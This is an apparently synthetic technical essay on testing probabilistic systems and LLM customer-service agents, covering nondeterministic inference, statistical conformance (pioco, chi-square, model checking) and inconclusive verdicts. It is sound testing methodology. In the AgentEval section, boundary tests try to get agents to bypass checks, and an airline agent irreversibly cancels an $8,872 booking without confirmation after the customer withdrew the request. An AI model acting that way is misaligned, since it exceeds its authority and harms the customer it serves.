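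The variation can be large. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different outputs, according to a summary on OpenAI's community forum titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of a small Qwen model on SGLang, a program for running language models.

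### The cost of repeatable outputs

Engineers can remove this source of variation with batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 runs by Thinking Machines Lab gave the same output, and all 50 trials within each SGLang test matched one another.

The fixed order prevents the kernels from using the fastest method for each batch. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34% with its two faster configurations, compared with 61.5% for the earlier version by Thinking Machines Lab. LMSYS recommended using the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. When the article appeared in September 2025, the mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

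A server that handles many customers may have to slow down all their requests to make one test repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic output, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415 tokens a second. The paper proposes a more selective method that avoids this slowdown.

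If the temperature is above zero, the laboratory also has to fix the random numbers used for sampling, which it can do with a seed, a starting number from which the software generates the others. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a seed controls only the sampling, and that repeatable calculations also need suitable kernels. SGLang's deterministic mode combines the two, so the same input and seed always give the same sample. This may not hold on a different graphics processor or software version, since either can change the numerical results.

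If the laboratory uses batch-invariant kernels to make its tests deterministic and the shop's server doesn't use them, the laboratory is testing a slightly different implementation. The two systems can give different outputs to the same request, and the laboratory's version never shows the failures that depend on batch size. It makes more sense to run the main test on the shop's normal configuration and use the deterministic mode to investigate failures.

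### When a failure does not recur

If a system varies between runs, it is a mistake to dismiss a failure because the laboratory cannot repeat it. Later passes don't cancel a violation, and an agent that breaks R1 in one run in a hundred has a 61% chance of passing 50 retries in a row. A laboratory may still be tempted to dismiss the failure because, under X.290, a test case should give the same verdict each time.

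Some test programs automatically retry failures and report only those that recur. This would make a measured failure rate far too low. If the agent fails independently in 1% of runs and the laboratory counts a failure only when the next run also fails, the recorded rate falls to 0.01%. The laboratory should use retries to look for a cause, and keep the original verdict unless it finds a mistake by the judge or a fault in the test.

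If the laboratory knows the seed and controls the server, it may be able to replay the exact failure. This helps an engineer find the cause, but it adds no evidence about how often the failure occurs. The replay repeats the same random draw, so it would fail every time even if the failure normally occurred in only one run in a million.

### A stable rate with unstable verdicts

In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave twelve models engineering problems in October 2026, some physically impossible. One type of problem described a spinning disk and asked, among other things, for the stresses left in it after a test at a stated speed. If that speed would burst the disk, there is no valid answer, and the model should report that it cannot solve the problem, which the researchers call a rejection.

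Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of the 18 impossible disks in the first run and 8 in a retest. The rates, 50% and 44%, look consistent. But the model gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18 disks. These figures are enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Rejected in retest | Not rejected in retest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected in first run | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Not rejected in first run | 3 | 6 | 9 |
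| Total | 8 | 10 | 18 |

If the verdicts in the two runs had been unrelated, about nine of the 18 would have matched by chance. Eleven matched, which is only slightly more, so the first run was a poor guide to which disks the model would reject in the second.

A developer who looked only at individual items could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the developer changed the model's instructions after the first run to correct the nine missed disks. Even if the change had no effect, it would appear to have fixed three of them and caused four new failures in a retest like this one. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was more consistent, with the same verdict on 15 of 18 disks, but it had rejected 17 of them in the first run, which left less room for change.

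What the retest shows depends on the requirement. If a system must never report an impossible design as solved, a miss in either run is a violation. The model missed nine of the 18 disks in the first run, and the retest added four more, so it failed to reject 13 at least once. If the requirement concerns the share of impossible designs that the model rejects, the rejection rates in the two runs matter more than the individual verdicts.

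The rate was also less certain than the two similar totals make it look. With only 18 items, the 95% confidence interval around the first result runs from about 29% to 71%. When Yang and Wang used the same disks and prompt in another experiment nine days after the main collection, Opus 5 rejected 13 of 18. The difference could be chance, but they say they can't rule out changes in how the provider served the model.

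### Failures caused by something else

The same study shows how much a result can depend on calls that produced no answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon received 20 impossible beam problems, which work much like the disk problems. It rejected three, accepted two and gave no answer to 15. Of those 15 calls, ten reached the 45-minute time limit and five ended after repeated errors in the harness, the program that sent the problems and collected the replies.

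Yang and Wang counted every call without an answer as a miss, so the model's rejection rate was 15%. On the five problems it answered, the rate was 60%. Neither figure shows what the model would have done with more time or a working harness.

The errors in these calls did not occur at random, which is a reason not to discard them as technical noise. In one group of technical failures, mostly involving sign-in, 71 occurred on impossible problems and 74 on solvable ones, as one would expect if the problems had nothing to do with the cause. Of the harness errors in Google's command-line program, 66 occurred on impossible problems and only 1 on a solvable one. The impossible problems, or the way the models handled them, probably made these errors more likely.

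The cause of a time-out is similarly hard to identify. The model may have worked for too long, or the provider's servers may have been slow, and the measured time included both. If the specification requires an answer within 45 minutes, the system as deployed has failed in either case. If the laboratory chose the limit for its own convenience, a time-out shows only that no answer arrived within that limit.

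A fault may also have been there before the agent started. *ProductWebBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that change existing websites. The agent completed all the requested work in 674 runs, but in 190 of those runs (28.2%), at least one check on the rest of the site failed. The researchers also ran the checks on the untouched sites to find out which problems the agents had caused.

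They had this comparison for 586 of the 674 runs. In 107 of those (18.3%), the agent broke something that had worked on the original site or earlier in the same run. At the end, 78 of the 586 runs (13.3%) had both a confirmed break of this kind and a check that still failed. The agents may also have caused the other failed checks, but the records are not enough to prove it.

Wu and colleagues tested the checks as well. All 479 correct reference solutions passed, and all 479 plausible but wrong ones failed. The shop's laboratory could do the same with two simple scripted agents, one that always tells the customer about a payment error and one that never does. If the first receives a fail for R3, the judge or the test environment is faulty. Running both agents before and after a test session would also help detect a fault that began partway through.

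Norman and colleagues warn that hosted models also change as providers update them, sometimes without notice. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has replaced a model with a cheaper or less precise version. This comparison is harder when the original model's outputs also vary between runs, because a different output doesn't prove that the model was replaced.

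A silent update to the judge can be just as misleading, because the agent's recorded failure rate might double overnight although the agent hasn't changed. To check for this, the laboratory can regularly run the judge on a fixed set of saved outputs with human labels. Because the outputs stay the same, a large shift in the verdicts points to a change in the judge.

### What the log must contain

If nobody can reproduce a failure, the log has to provide the evidence that a second run would otherwise have supplied. It should contain the answers to these questions:

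| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Did the output violate the requirement? | The wording of the requirement at the time, and every message, tool call and tool result, in order and with times |
| Did the judge classify it correctly? | The judge's version, instructions, verdict and stated reasons, plus any human review |
| Which implementation produced it? | The dated model version, the agent's instructions and code, the sampling settings and seed, and the serving software and hardware |
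| Could the test have caused it? | The initial state of the simulated database, all time limits and error messages, and the results of control runs from the same session |
| Did the laboratory select this result? | Every attempt, including retries and runs that ended early |

The exact output is the most important item to save, because another person or a better judge can assess it again at any time and discover a misreading that the verdict "fail" alone would not reveal. Saving the requirement also matters for reassessment, because a developer may change its wording after the test. In *ProductWebBench*, a verdict counts only if it is more recent than the final version of the task's specification.

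A laboratory that uses a hosted model usually can't see the batch size or the server load. The probabilities of the leading tokens would show whether the agent had been close to choosing another action, but most providers in the study by Norman and colleagues did not make them available. Without these details, a failure is harder to explain, but the output can still prove that it occurred.

Yang and Wang saved every model reply and can recalculate all their results from the saved files, so a reader can confirm that Opus 5 reported a particular impossible disk as solved. But they identified the model only as "claude-opus-5", with no dated version. If the provider changed the model behind that name during October, a reader cannot tell from the records which version gave the answer.

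For the shop's agent, one complete log could prove a violation of R1. It would show a customer's request, a call to the payment tool, and a successful refund, with no earlier lookup of that order. The control runs before and after it would have passed, and the version numbers would match the agent on sale.

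## How can conformance to a stated probability be defined and tested?

Whether an implementation meets a probability stated in its specification is a question of conformance. This applies to R2, the requirement that the shop's agent resolve at least 95% of eligible requests correctly, even though R2 looks like a reliability target and ISO/IEC leave reliability outside conformance testing. Probabilistic ioco (pioco) extends ioco to specifications that state probabilities and adds a statistical test to the usual verdict. It works well for small protocols, but nobody can write down the probability of every output of a language model, so the specification has to state the probability of a checkable property instead.

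### Is a rate a matter of conformance?

*Recommendation X.290* (1995) judges behaviour one exchange at a time. A single exchange can't have a rate, so R2 doesn't fit that definition.

Some protocols require random behaviour. In binary exponential backoff, which is part of the IEEE 802.3 network standard, computers whose messages collide on a shared line wait before trying again. After i collisions, each computer picks a random waiting time from 0 to 2^i − 1. A computer that always picked 0 would never do anything forbidden in a single exchange, but two such computers would collide forever. To find this fault, a tester has to check the probabilities of the waiting times.

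The objection is right about measurement without a target, because the specification then contains nothing to compare the agent's measured reliability with. If the specification requires the agent to resolve at least 95% of eligible requests correctly, testers can check whether it conforms. For that test to be fair, the shop must also state which requests are eligible and how the judge recognizes a correct resolution. The result is still not a verdict in the sense of ISO/IEC 9646, because those verdicts apply to single executions of a test case, and this result applies to a set of runs.

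### Open choices and probabilistic choices

*ioco theory for probabilistic automata* (Gerhold and Stoelinga, 2015) introduced pioco. *Model-based testing of probabilistic systems* (Gerhold and Stoelinga, 2017) added internal steps, proofs that the tests are correct, and case studies.

A transition in a probabilistic input-output automaton leads to a probability distribution instead of the single state it would lead to in an ordinary transition system. When an input arrives, the next state is random. When the system produces an output, both the output and the next state are random. Silence still counts as an output.

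The specification can also leave a choice open. Suppose the shop allows either a refund or a replacement for a damaged item. The specification then has two transitions, and the developer may use either or both. If the shop instead wants to compare the two remedies, it may require the agent to choose between them at random. The specification then has a single transition, with a probability of 1/2 for each remedy. The two specifications are equivalent under ioco because they allow the same outputs.

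An open choice has no probability of its own, so nobody can calculate the probability of a trace until the choice is settled. The theory settles it with a scheduler, a rule that takes the history so far and picks the next transition, possibly at random, or stops the run. With a given scheduler, the probability of a path through the automaton is the product of the probabilities along it. A tester can't see the states, so the probability of a trace is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that produce it. The list of traces and their probabilities is called a trace distribution.

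A specification with open choices has many trace distributions, one for each way of settling those choices. If the shop leaves the remedy open, a scheduler can give a refund any probability from 0 to 1. If the shop requires an even split, a refund has probability 1/2 under every scheduler that lets the agent answer.

A specification can express R2 by combining the two kinds of choice. It needs an open choice between two transitions. One gives a correct resolution with 95% probability and a wrong one with 5% probability, and the other always gives a correct resolution. By mixing them, a scheduler can produce any success rate from 95% to 100%, but none lower.

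### The pioco relation

An implementation i conforms to a specification s under pioco if and only if

for every length k and every trace distribution D of s with length k: outcont_i(D) ⊆ outcont_s(D).

Here outcont_i(D) is the set of distributions that i can produce by extending D with one more output or silence. Each must give the first k events the same probabilities as D. Pioco compares these sets of distributions instead of the sets of outputs after a trace that ioco compares.

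For example, let D be the distribution in which a request arrives with certainty. An agent that then gives a refund 60% of the time extends D to a distribution with 60% refunds and 40% replacements. The even-split specification has no such extension, so the agent doesn't conform to it. The open specification has one, because a scheduler can choose a refund with 60% probability.

| Agent's response to a request | Open specification | Even-split specification |
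|---|---|---|
| Always a refund | Conforms | Does not conform |
| Refund 50%, replacement 50% | Conforms | Conforms |
| Refund 60%, replacement 40% | Conforms | Does not conform |
| Either remedy, with the choice left open | Conforms | Does not conform |
| A voucher once in a million requests, otherwise an even split | Does not conform | Does not conform |

Gerhold and Stoelinga prove that if neither the specification nor the implementation contains probabilistic choices, the implementation conforms under pioco exactly when it conforms under ioco. In this sense, pioco extends ioco without changing the meaning of existing specifications. But ioco lets an implementation produce fewer outputs than the specification allows, while pioco does not permit this where the specification fixes a probability, as in the example of the refund-only agent.

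Pioco is as strict as ioco about forbidden outputs. If the voucher agent's specification assigns vouchers zero probability, any positive probability violates it, so a model that samples from its full softmax distribution fails under both relations.

### A verdict in two parts

The functional verdict comes from ioco, so a run with a forbidden output fails at once, and the implementation fails with it.

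To reach the statistical verdict, the laboratory runs the implementation many times, resetting it before each run, and counts how often each trace occurs. It also chooses a significance level α, the largest acceptable probability of failing a conforming implementation. The implementation passes the statistical part if at least one scheduler of the specification would make the observed frequencies likely enough. It passes overall only if it passes both parts.

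In practice, Gerhold and Stoelinga compare the frequencies with a chi-square score:

χ² = sum over all traces of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count.

If the specification leaves choices open, the expected counts depend on the scheduler, so the laboratory looks for the scheduler with the lowest score. The implementation fails if even that score exceeds a critical value that depends on α and the number of possible traces. The search can take a lot of computation because this optimization problem is NP-hard in general.

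Suppose the shop requires an even split, and the agent gives a refund in 60 of 100 runs. The expected counts are 50 refunds and 50 replacements, so

χ² = (60 − 50)²/50 + (40 − 50)²/50 = 2 + 2 = 4.

With two possible outcomes and α = 5%, the critical value is 3.84, so the agent fails. The p-value is about 0.046, which means that an agent whose true probabilities were exactly even would score at least this high in about 4.6% of such tests, according to the chi-square approximation. The p-value is not the probability that the agent conforms. At α = 1%, the critical value is 6.63, and the agent would pass with the same 60 refunds.

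The result is also borderline, so the verdict depends on the method. Gerhold and Stoelinga treated the same case as 100 tosses of a fair coin. They applied the definition directly, finding the narrowest range around 50% that a fair coin stays within more than 95% of the time. That range is 40 to 60 heads, so their rule accepts 60. An exact calculation gives the same verdict, because a fair coin gives a result at least ten away from 50 in about 5.7% of tests. The laboratory should therefore choose both α and the method before it sees any results.

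At the 5% level, a pass is much weaker evidence of conformance than a fail is of non-conformance. The test assumes that the agent conforms and fails it only if the runs are hard to reconcile with that assumption. If the laboratory stopped after ten runs with six refunds, the score would be only 0.4 and the agent would pass, although the observed share would still be 60%. A laboratory that wanted its client to pass could therefore do fewer runs.

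### Soundness and completeness when errors are possible

Under ioco, a sound test suite never fails a conforming implementation. A statistical test can fail one by chance, so Gerhold and Stoelinga call a test suite sound if a conforming implementation passes with probability at least 1 − α when the number of runs is large enough. They prove that every test case their algorithm generates has this property.

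A conforming implementation is more likely to fail a suite than a single test case, because it must pass every test case in the suite. If a suite has 20 test cases, each with α = 5% and its own independent set of runs, a conforming implementation has about a 64% chance of failing at least one. The laboratory can correct for this by using a smaller α for each test case. For example, an α of 0.25% keeps the overall risk to at most 5%.

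Completeness is the counterpart of exhaustiveness under ioco. For any non-conforming implementation, the full set of test cases contains one whose probability of exposing the fault approaches 100% as the number of runs grows. As with ioco, the full set is usually infinite. The result also doesn't establish how many runs are needed to expose a given fault. If the agent's true refund rate is 60%, a test with 100 runs and the chi-square rule above fails the agent only about 54% of the time.

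Very large samples cause the opposite problem for an exact probability. If an agent gives a refund in 50.2% of a million runs, the score is 16 and the agent fails, though the shop would hardly care about a difference of 0.2 percentage points. Real systems are unlikely to match a stated probability exactly, so almost any system will fail if the laboratory runs it often enough. A specification should therefore state a range, such as 48% to 52%. R2 avoids the problem because it sets only a minimum.

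### The case studies

Gerhold and Stoelinga tested three small programs, running each one 100,000 times, with α = 10%. The test tool JTorX generated the test cases and recorded the runs. None of the runs contained a forbidden output, so every verdict depended on the statistical part of the test.

The first program simulates a die by tossing coins. It sometimes uses a fair die and sometimes an unfair one, whose coin lands on heads 90% of the time. In 100,000 runs, each of the six results occurred between 8,702 and 29,928 times. The program failed against a specification that requires a fair die, because the score was about 31,120, far above the critical value of 9.24. It passed against a specification that leaves the choice of die open, because the best scheduler used the fair die 49.81% of the time and gave a score of 5.14. Leaving the choice open gives the developer more freedom but makes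 faults harder to detect.

The second program was binary exponential backoff for two computers. Twelve different traces occurred, and the chi-square score was 14.84, below the critical value of 17.28, so the program passed. Four of the twelve counts were outside the ranges the researchers calculated for each trace alone. The chi-square test combines all the deviations, so a program can pass with a few large ones if the rest are small.

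The third was a protocol from the FireWire standard, in which two devices toss coins to decide which becomes the leader. Heads means a short wait and tails a long one. The researchers also built four faulty versions, called mutants, in which the two coins were biased in opposite directions. The critical value was again 17.28.

| Version | Chance of a short wait for device 1 | Chance of a short wait for device 2 | χ² | Verdict |
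|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 50% | 9.34 | Pass |
| Mutant 1 | 10% | 90% | 169,300 | Fail |
| Mutant 2 | 40% | 60% | 8,175 | Fail |
| Mutant 3 | 45% | 55% | 2,185 | Fail |
| Mutant 4 | 49% | 51% | 99.22 | Fail |

The test detected a bias of just one percentage point because it used 100,000 runs. With 1,000 runs, that bias would have added only about 1 to the score on average, and the fourth mutant would usually have passed. The programs were also very small. The two protocols had only twelve possible traces each, and the researchers knew the correct probability of every trace.

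### Statistical model checking and the undecided answer

Model checking, a separate field, deals with similar requirements. A probabilistic model checker takes a formal model of a system and calculates the probability that a run has a certain property, for example that the agent eventually tells the customer about an error. It then compares the result with a required minimum or maximum. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies this method to text generation, but the method needs a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to the next. The paper writes this chain in the language of an existing tool, PRISM.

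Statistical model checking replaces the calculation with sampling. The tester generates many runs, checks whether each one has the property, and uses a statistical test to decide whether the property's probability meets the requirement. The runs may come from a model or from the system itself. *ProbTest* (2025) notes that it is difficult to obtain a model from source code. Its method for testing programs that make random choices avoids this difficulty by treating the program as a black box that the tester only has to execute.

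Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004), in *Statistical model checking of black-box probabilistic systems*, considered the harder case of a system already in use, which the tester can watch but not control. The shop would be in this position if it had only the logs of real conversations. It could check R2 on them but couldn't produce more examples of a rare situation. With a fixed set of runs, a tester can calculate how strong the evidence is but can't guarantee a low error rate in advance.

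Any yes-or-no test has difficulty when the true probability is close to the threshold. An agent with a success rate of 94.99% violates R2 and one with 95.01% satisfies it, but no practical number of runs can tell them apart. Earlier statistical methods therefore defined an indifference region around the threshold, such as 94% to 96%. They limited the probability of a wrong answer only if the true rate was outside that region. Inside it, they still returned a yes or no, but without that guarantee.

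*Error control for probabilistic model checking* (Younes, 2006) introduced a method that can also report an undecided result. The method can limit the probability of a wrong answer whatever the true rate is, because it doesn't have to decide when the evidence is weak. In a test of R2, 980 correct resolutions in 1,000 runs would be strong evidence for a pass, and 900 for a fail. With 950, the true rate could easily be on either side of 95%, so the result should be undecided.

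Allowing an undecided verdict corrects the main weakness of the statistical verdict in pioco, which has only pass and fail. Under pioco's chi-square rule, nine correct resolutions in ten runs would be a pass for R2 because they are compatible with a rate of 95%, even though they are just as compatible with a rate of 85%. With the third verdict, the laboratory can reserve a pass for runs that support the requirement, instead of giving one whenever the runs don't contradict it.

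### Specifying a property instead of a distribution

To use pioco on complete outputs, the shop would have to state the probability of every message the agent might send. Even if it could, the test would be useless, because nearly every message would be unique and almost all the expected counts would be close to zero. The chi-square approximation needs each expected count to be at least about five.

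Testing a whole distribution is possible when the correct one has a compact description. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) presents a test of whether a black-box model's outputs follow a known reference distribution. The reference must be a weighted automaton, which assigns a probability to each string through its transitions, or an equivalent expression. The test reduces the infinite set of possible strings to a finite one and then applies an existing method. It could suit a model that must produce random codes in a fixed format, but the shop has no such reference distribution for replies to customers.

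Another approach is to compare the model with itself. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) measures how much a model's distribution of outputs shifts when the tester changes the input or the system. The shop could use this to find out whether an update changed the agent's behaviour, but this wouldn't establish conformance, because the old version may have violated the specification too. *ProbTest* also describes earlier work in which the tester specifies a statistical relation between the outputs for related inputs. For example, the shop could require the refund rate to be the same for customers who write in English and in Spanish. This is a conformance requirement that the shop can test without knowing what the refund rate should be.

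The most practical option for R2 is to sort the runs into correct and wrong. The specification then needs only one probability, however many different messages count as correct. Absolute requirements such as R1 stay in the functional part of the verdict.

This makes the test feasible, but it can no longer find faults that leave the rate unchanged. Suppose 3% of eligible requests are in Spanish, and the agent gets all of these wrong and all the others right. Its success rate is 97%, so it still satisfies R2. If the shop wants to catch this fault, it has to write a separate requirement for requests in Spanish and test the agent on enough of them.

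A single rate also hides patterns over time. One of Gerhold and Stoelinga's examples is a music player that should choose between two songs at random. A faulty version never plays the same song twice in a row, so each song still makes up half of the total. Counting pairs of consecutive songs reveals the fault, because two of the four possible pairs never occur. Similarly, if a wrong answer makes the agent more likely to give another one later in the same conversation, the shop needs a requirement about whole conversations as well as single answers.

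The probability of a property also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. A refund that is $10 too high and one that is $10,000 too high each count as one wrong resolution. The shop can set a different maximum rate for each kind of failure, but serious failures are often rare, and a chi-square test on a few hundred runs is unsuitable for rare failures.

### When runs count as independent draws

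These statistical tests usually treat the runs as independent draws with the same probability of success. Gerhold and Stoelinga explicitly assume that the same trace distribution governs every run. Their earlier paper allowed a different distribution for each run and compared the observed frequencies with the average. Both versions require that the result of one run doesn't affect another.

If the laboratory repeats one prompt, the randomness comes from the agent. For the runs to be independent draws with the same probability, several conditions must hold:

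- The software draws new random numbers for every run.
- No run leaves anything behind. Besides resetting the agent and the order database, the laboratory has to make sure that the service doesn't return a stored answer to a repeated question.
- The implementation and its surroundings stay the same. If the payment simulator breaks down for ten minutes, all the runs in that period may fail together.
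- The results don't determine when the laboratory stops, unless its statistical method allows for this. Otherwise it could keep going until the success rate happened to look good.

A test like this supports a conclusion only about that prompt. An agent may handle one complaint about a damaged lamp correctly in 99% of runs and a slightly different complaint correctly in 60%.

R2 applies to eligible requests in general, so the laboratory has to sample the requests too. Gerhold and Stoelinga distinguish their work from statistical testing, in which testers choose the inputs at random but don't check whether the system's own random choices have the right probabilities. A test of R2 involves both random inputs and random choices by the system. The laboratory first defines a population, such as all eligible requests from the past three months. It then draws requests at random from that population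 and runs each one once in a fresh environment.

Requests may have very different success rates, but this doesn't make the runs dependent. Suppose the agent always succeeds on 90% of requests and half the time on the other 10%. It then succeeds on a randomly drawn request with a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. This is true for every draw, because the laboratory doesn't know in advance which kind of request it will get.

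The runs are no longer independent if the laboratory draws 100 requests and runs each ten times. If the first run on a request fails, the request is probably a hard one, and the other nine are more likely to fail too. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the total into an equivalent number of independent runs:

equivalent runs = n / (1 + (r − 1)ρ).

Here n is the total number of runs, r is the number of runs per request, and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same request. ρ is 0 if every request is equally hard and 1 if each request always succeeds or always fails.

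| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent runs, from 100 requests with ten runs each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 526 |
| 0.5 | 182 |
| 1 | 100 |

A laboratory that treated the total as 1,000 independent runs could therefore be far too confident. If it has many requests, it learns more about R2 by running 1,000 of them once each than by running fewer requests repeatedly. Repeated runs still help it find out whether the failures come from a few hard requests or whether every request fails occasionally.

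Many tests of AI systems use a fixed list of prompts that somebody wrote or selected. The laboratory can run each prompt once and estimate the average success rate on that list, even though the prompts have different rates. But the list isn't a random sample of what customers ask, and running it more times doesn't change that. The agent may therefore fail the test but satisfy R2 in the shop if the list has many unusual complaints, or pass the test but violate R2 in the shop if the listed requests are easy.

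The same problem arises when another language model plays the customer. Its requests may be independent draws, but from the simulator's population rather than the shop's. The laboratory can check how the two differ by comparing simulated requests with a sample of real ones, for instance in length, language and type of complaint. Real requests also change with the season and the products on sale, so a pass for R2 applies to the period and customers from which the laboratory drew its sample.

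## When is a single run inconclusive, and how should it be counted?

The statistical tests for R2 classify every run as correct or wrong. For R3, which requires the agent to tell the customer about a payment error, some runs are neither, because the agent never calls the payment tool and so never encounters an error. Protocol engineers developed precise rules for recognizing these inconclusive runs, but they expected only a few. An agent that chooses its own steps in a conversation can produce many, and whether it passes can depend on how the laboratory counts them.

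### Inconclusive branches in TGV

*Test Generation Derived from Model-Checking* (Jéron and Morel) describes the algorithms behind TGV, a tool that generates test cases from a specification and a test purpose. The engineer writes the test purpose as a small transition system and marks at least one state as Accept, meaning that the run has achieved its purpose. For R3, an error from the payment tool would lead from the first state to the second, and a message telling the customer about the error would lead to Accept. *Specification-based test generation with TGV* (Calamé, 2005) explains that TGV fills in everything else that might happen along the way, so the engineer doesn't have to list it.

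TGV combines the purpose with the specification and computes which states can still lead to Accept. If a message from the tester would make Accept unreachable, TGV removes it from the test case, because the tester never has to send it. TGV can't remove the implementation's outputs this way. If the specification allows an output but Accept is unreachable after it, that branch ends in inconclusive. An output that the specification doesn't allow ends in fail.

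Suppose the shop's specification lets the agent ask for a photograph, and lets it send a replacement instead of attempting a refund. A test case for R3 would then treat the agent's outputs as follows:

| Agent's output | Allowed? | Can the run still achieve its purpose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a photograph | Yes | Yes | The test continues |
| Sends a replacement without attempting a refund | Yes | No | Inconclusive |
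| Tells the customer about the payment error | Yes | It has done so | Pass |
| Says after the error that the money is on its way | No | No longer matters | Fail |

Jéron and Morel require that a test case never give an inconclusive verdict while a pass is still possible. In the earlier example of the damaged lamp, a test case from TGV would have made the simulated customer send the photograph, and the run would have continued instead of ending there as inconclusive.

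They also criticize generators whose tests follow a single sequence of events and stop as soon as the implementation makes a different valid choice. Such tests can produce many inconclusive verdicts, which a more adaptive test would avoid. A simulated customer who sends the same five messages whatever the agent replies has the same weakness.

The engineer can also mark states the test should avoid, which Calamé calls refuse states. An implementation that enters one gets an inconclusive verdict rather than a fail, provided the specification allows what it did.

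### Runs that stop too early

Spec Explorer, a model-based testing tool from Microsoft, has a broader definition of inconclusive. According to *Test Results and Conformance*, a test passes only if it ends in an accepting state of the model. It is inconclusive if it finds no conformance error but stops at some other point, usually because it has reached its length limit, when it might still have gone on to pass. A problem in the model also makes the result inconclusive, although protocol testers would record that as a test case error.

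Spec Explorer can also be stricter than TGV. It fails any run that reaches a non-accepting state where the model has no further steps. If an engineer marked only the state after the error notice as accepting, an agent would fail for sending a replacement, even though the shop allows it. Marking the state after a replacement as accepting too would avoid this, but the agent would then pass a test of error handling without encountering an error.

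For conversational agents, the limit is usually a number of turns. It helps to record why a run was inconclusive, because a higher limit could settle some runs but not others. An agent that is still asking questions at turn ten might have called the payment tool at turn twelve, but extra turns can't help once the agent has sent a replacement. For protocols, Baumgarten similarly suggested distinguishing inconclusive verdicts caused by exceptional behaviour of the medium from those caused by a test that could never have settled the question.

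### How protocol testers handled these runs

The obvious response to a lost connection is to try again, which the protocol standard allowed for.

Test writers also separated the preamble, the steps that prepare the implementation, from the main part of the test. In ETSI's function library, an error in the main part sets the verdict to fail, while an error in the preamble sets it to inconclusive because the main part hasn't started. This convention is risky for the shop's agent. If the agent issues a refund without a lookup during another test's preamble, it has broken R1, and the laboratory has to record a fail. The laboratory therefore needs to check the absolute requirements from the first message to the last.

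When repetition didn't help, a person examined the log. ISO/IEC (1995) treated this analysis as a proper part of testing, as long as the operator followed procedures that led to objective results. OIW's *Stable Implementation Agreements for Open Systems Interconnection Protocols* (1993) gave guidelines for reporting the outcome. OIW was the implementors' workshop associated with NIST, the US standards institute. Its guidelines distinguish several reasons why a test might not achieve its purpose:

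| Situation | Entry in the test report |
|---|---|
| The product doesn't have the feature | Test deselected |
| A defect in the test prevents it from achieving its purpose | Selected, "not run" |
| The verdict is inconclusive and the test has no defect | Selected, "run", with a written justification |

A test that the laboratory had executed could still count as "not run", and OIW warned readers that this was not the normal English meaning. For an inconclusive verdict, the analyst had to find no evidence of non-conformance, no known effect on the product's ability to work with others, and no defect in the test. Sometimes a test was too narrow for its purpose and gave an inconclusive verdict to valid behaviour. The laboratory then followed the test supplier's instructions to find out whether the purpose could be achieved.

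In *Formal Test Purposes and the Validity of Test Cases*, Deussen and Tobies propose checking this in advance by simulating the test case against a formal description of its purpose. The shop's laboratory could use its scripted agents for this too. If one of them always attempts a refund and the payment error still never appears, the test is at fault.

The 1993 guidelines require that inconclusive runs stay visible and that someone explain each one. This is practical for a handful of runs per product, but hardly for thousands of conversations. The guidelines also don't limit how many inconclusive verdicts a product may have.

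### A study of conversational agents

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the three verdicts to simulated customer-service agents for an airline, a retailer, a telecoms company and a bank. Its program, AgentEval, has access only to the chat. It first holds 12 conversations with an agent (16 with the bank's) and draws a graph of what the agent does and in what order. A language model then writes up to 50 functional tests, which repeat tasks the agent has already completed, and up to 50 boundary tests, which try to get the agent to bypass a check it should enforce.

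In one boundary test, the airline's agent received a request to cancel a trip, then a message withdrawing the request. The agent had already cancelled the $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation.

In each test, a language model plays the customer for at most ten turns. A separate judge then reads the conversation and returns "inconclusive" when the conversation doesn't show whether the agent met the criteria, for instance because the agent never reached a prerequisite or the turns ran out. Another model, the auditor, then checks the verdict with access to the agent's source code, database and tool calls.

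The table gives the average share of inconclusive runs over five repetitions of the experiment.

| Agent | Functional tests | Boundary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 11% | 8% |
| Retail | 5% | 5% |
| Telecoms | 10% | 6% |
| Banking | 19% | 12% |

These figures include runs that the judge had passed or failed even though, according to the auditor, the tested behaviour never appeared. They also include runs cut short by a runtime error in the agent. Including the crashed runs is questionable, because a crash may violate a specification that requires an answer.

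Lin and colleagues don't report the shares of passes and fails, but their averages imply roughly 945 valid boundary runs, of which about 80% passed, 12% failed and 8% were inconclusive.

The judge's fails were much less reliable than its reported false-alarm rates suggest. It failed only 3% to 7% of the boundary runs in which, according to the auditor, the agent had behaved correctly. But when the researchers hand-checked the 81 boundary runs in which the judge and auditor both found the agent at fault, they confirmed only 43. For functional tests, they confirmed 43 of 69. The averages imply that the auditor had rejected about 35 other boundary fails, so only a little over a third of the judge's boundary fails were confirmed faults.

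To find out how many faults the judge missed, the researchers edited 89 correct conversations so that each contained a fault. The judge detected 74.3 of these on average, or 83%. The researchers also planted faults in the agents. AgentEval caught 28 of 32 agents with an altered policy rule, on average, but only 17 of 29 with a broken tool.

Some of the broken tools went undetected because of inconclusive verdicts. The retail agent sometimes noticed that a tool's result was wrong and transferred the customer to a human, as its policy required, and the judge called the run inconclusive. Because the fault had caused these verdicts, a laboratory that discarded the runs would have lost evidence of the fault.

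The shop's laboratory has an advantage over AgentEval because it controls the payment tool. A few lines of code can check whether the tool returned an error, and the judge has to read only the conversations where it did.

### What to do with 35 inconclusive runs

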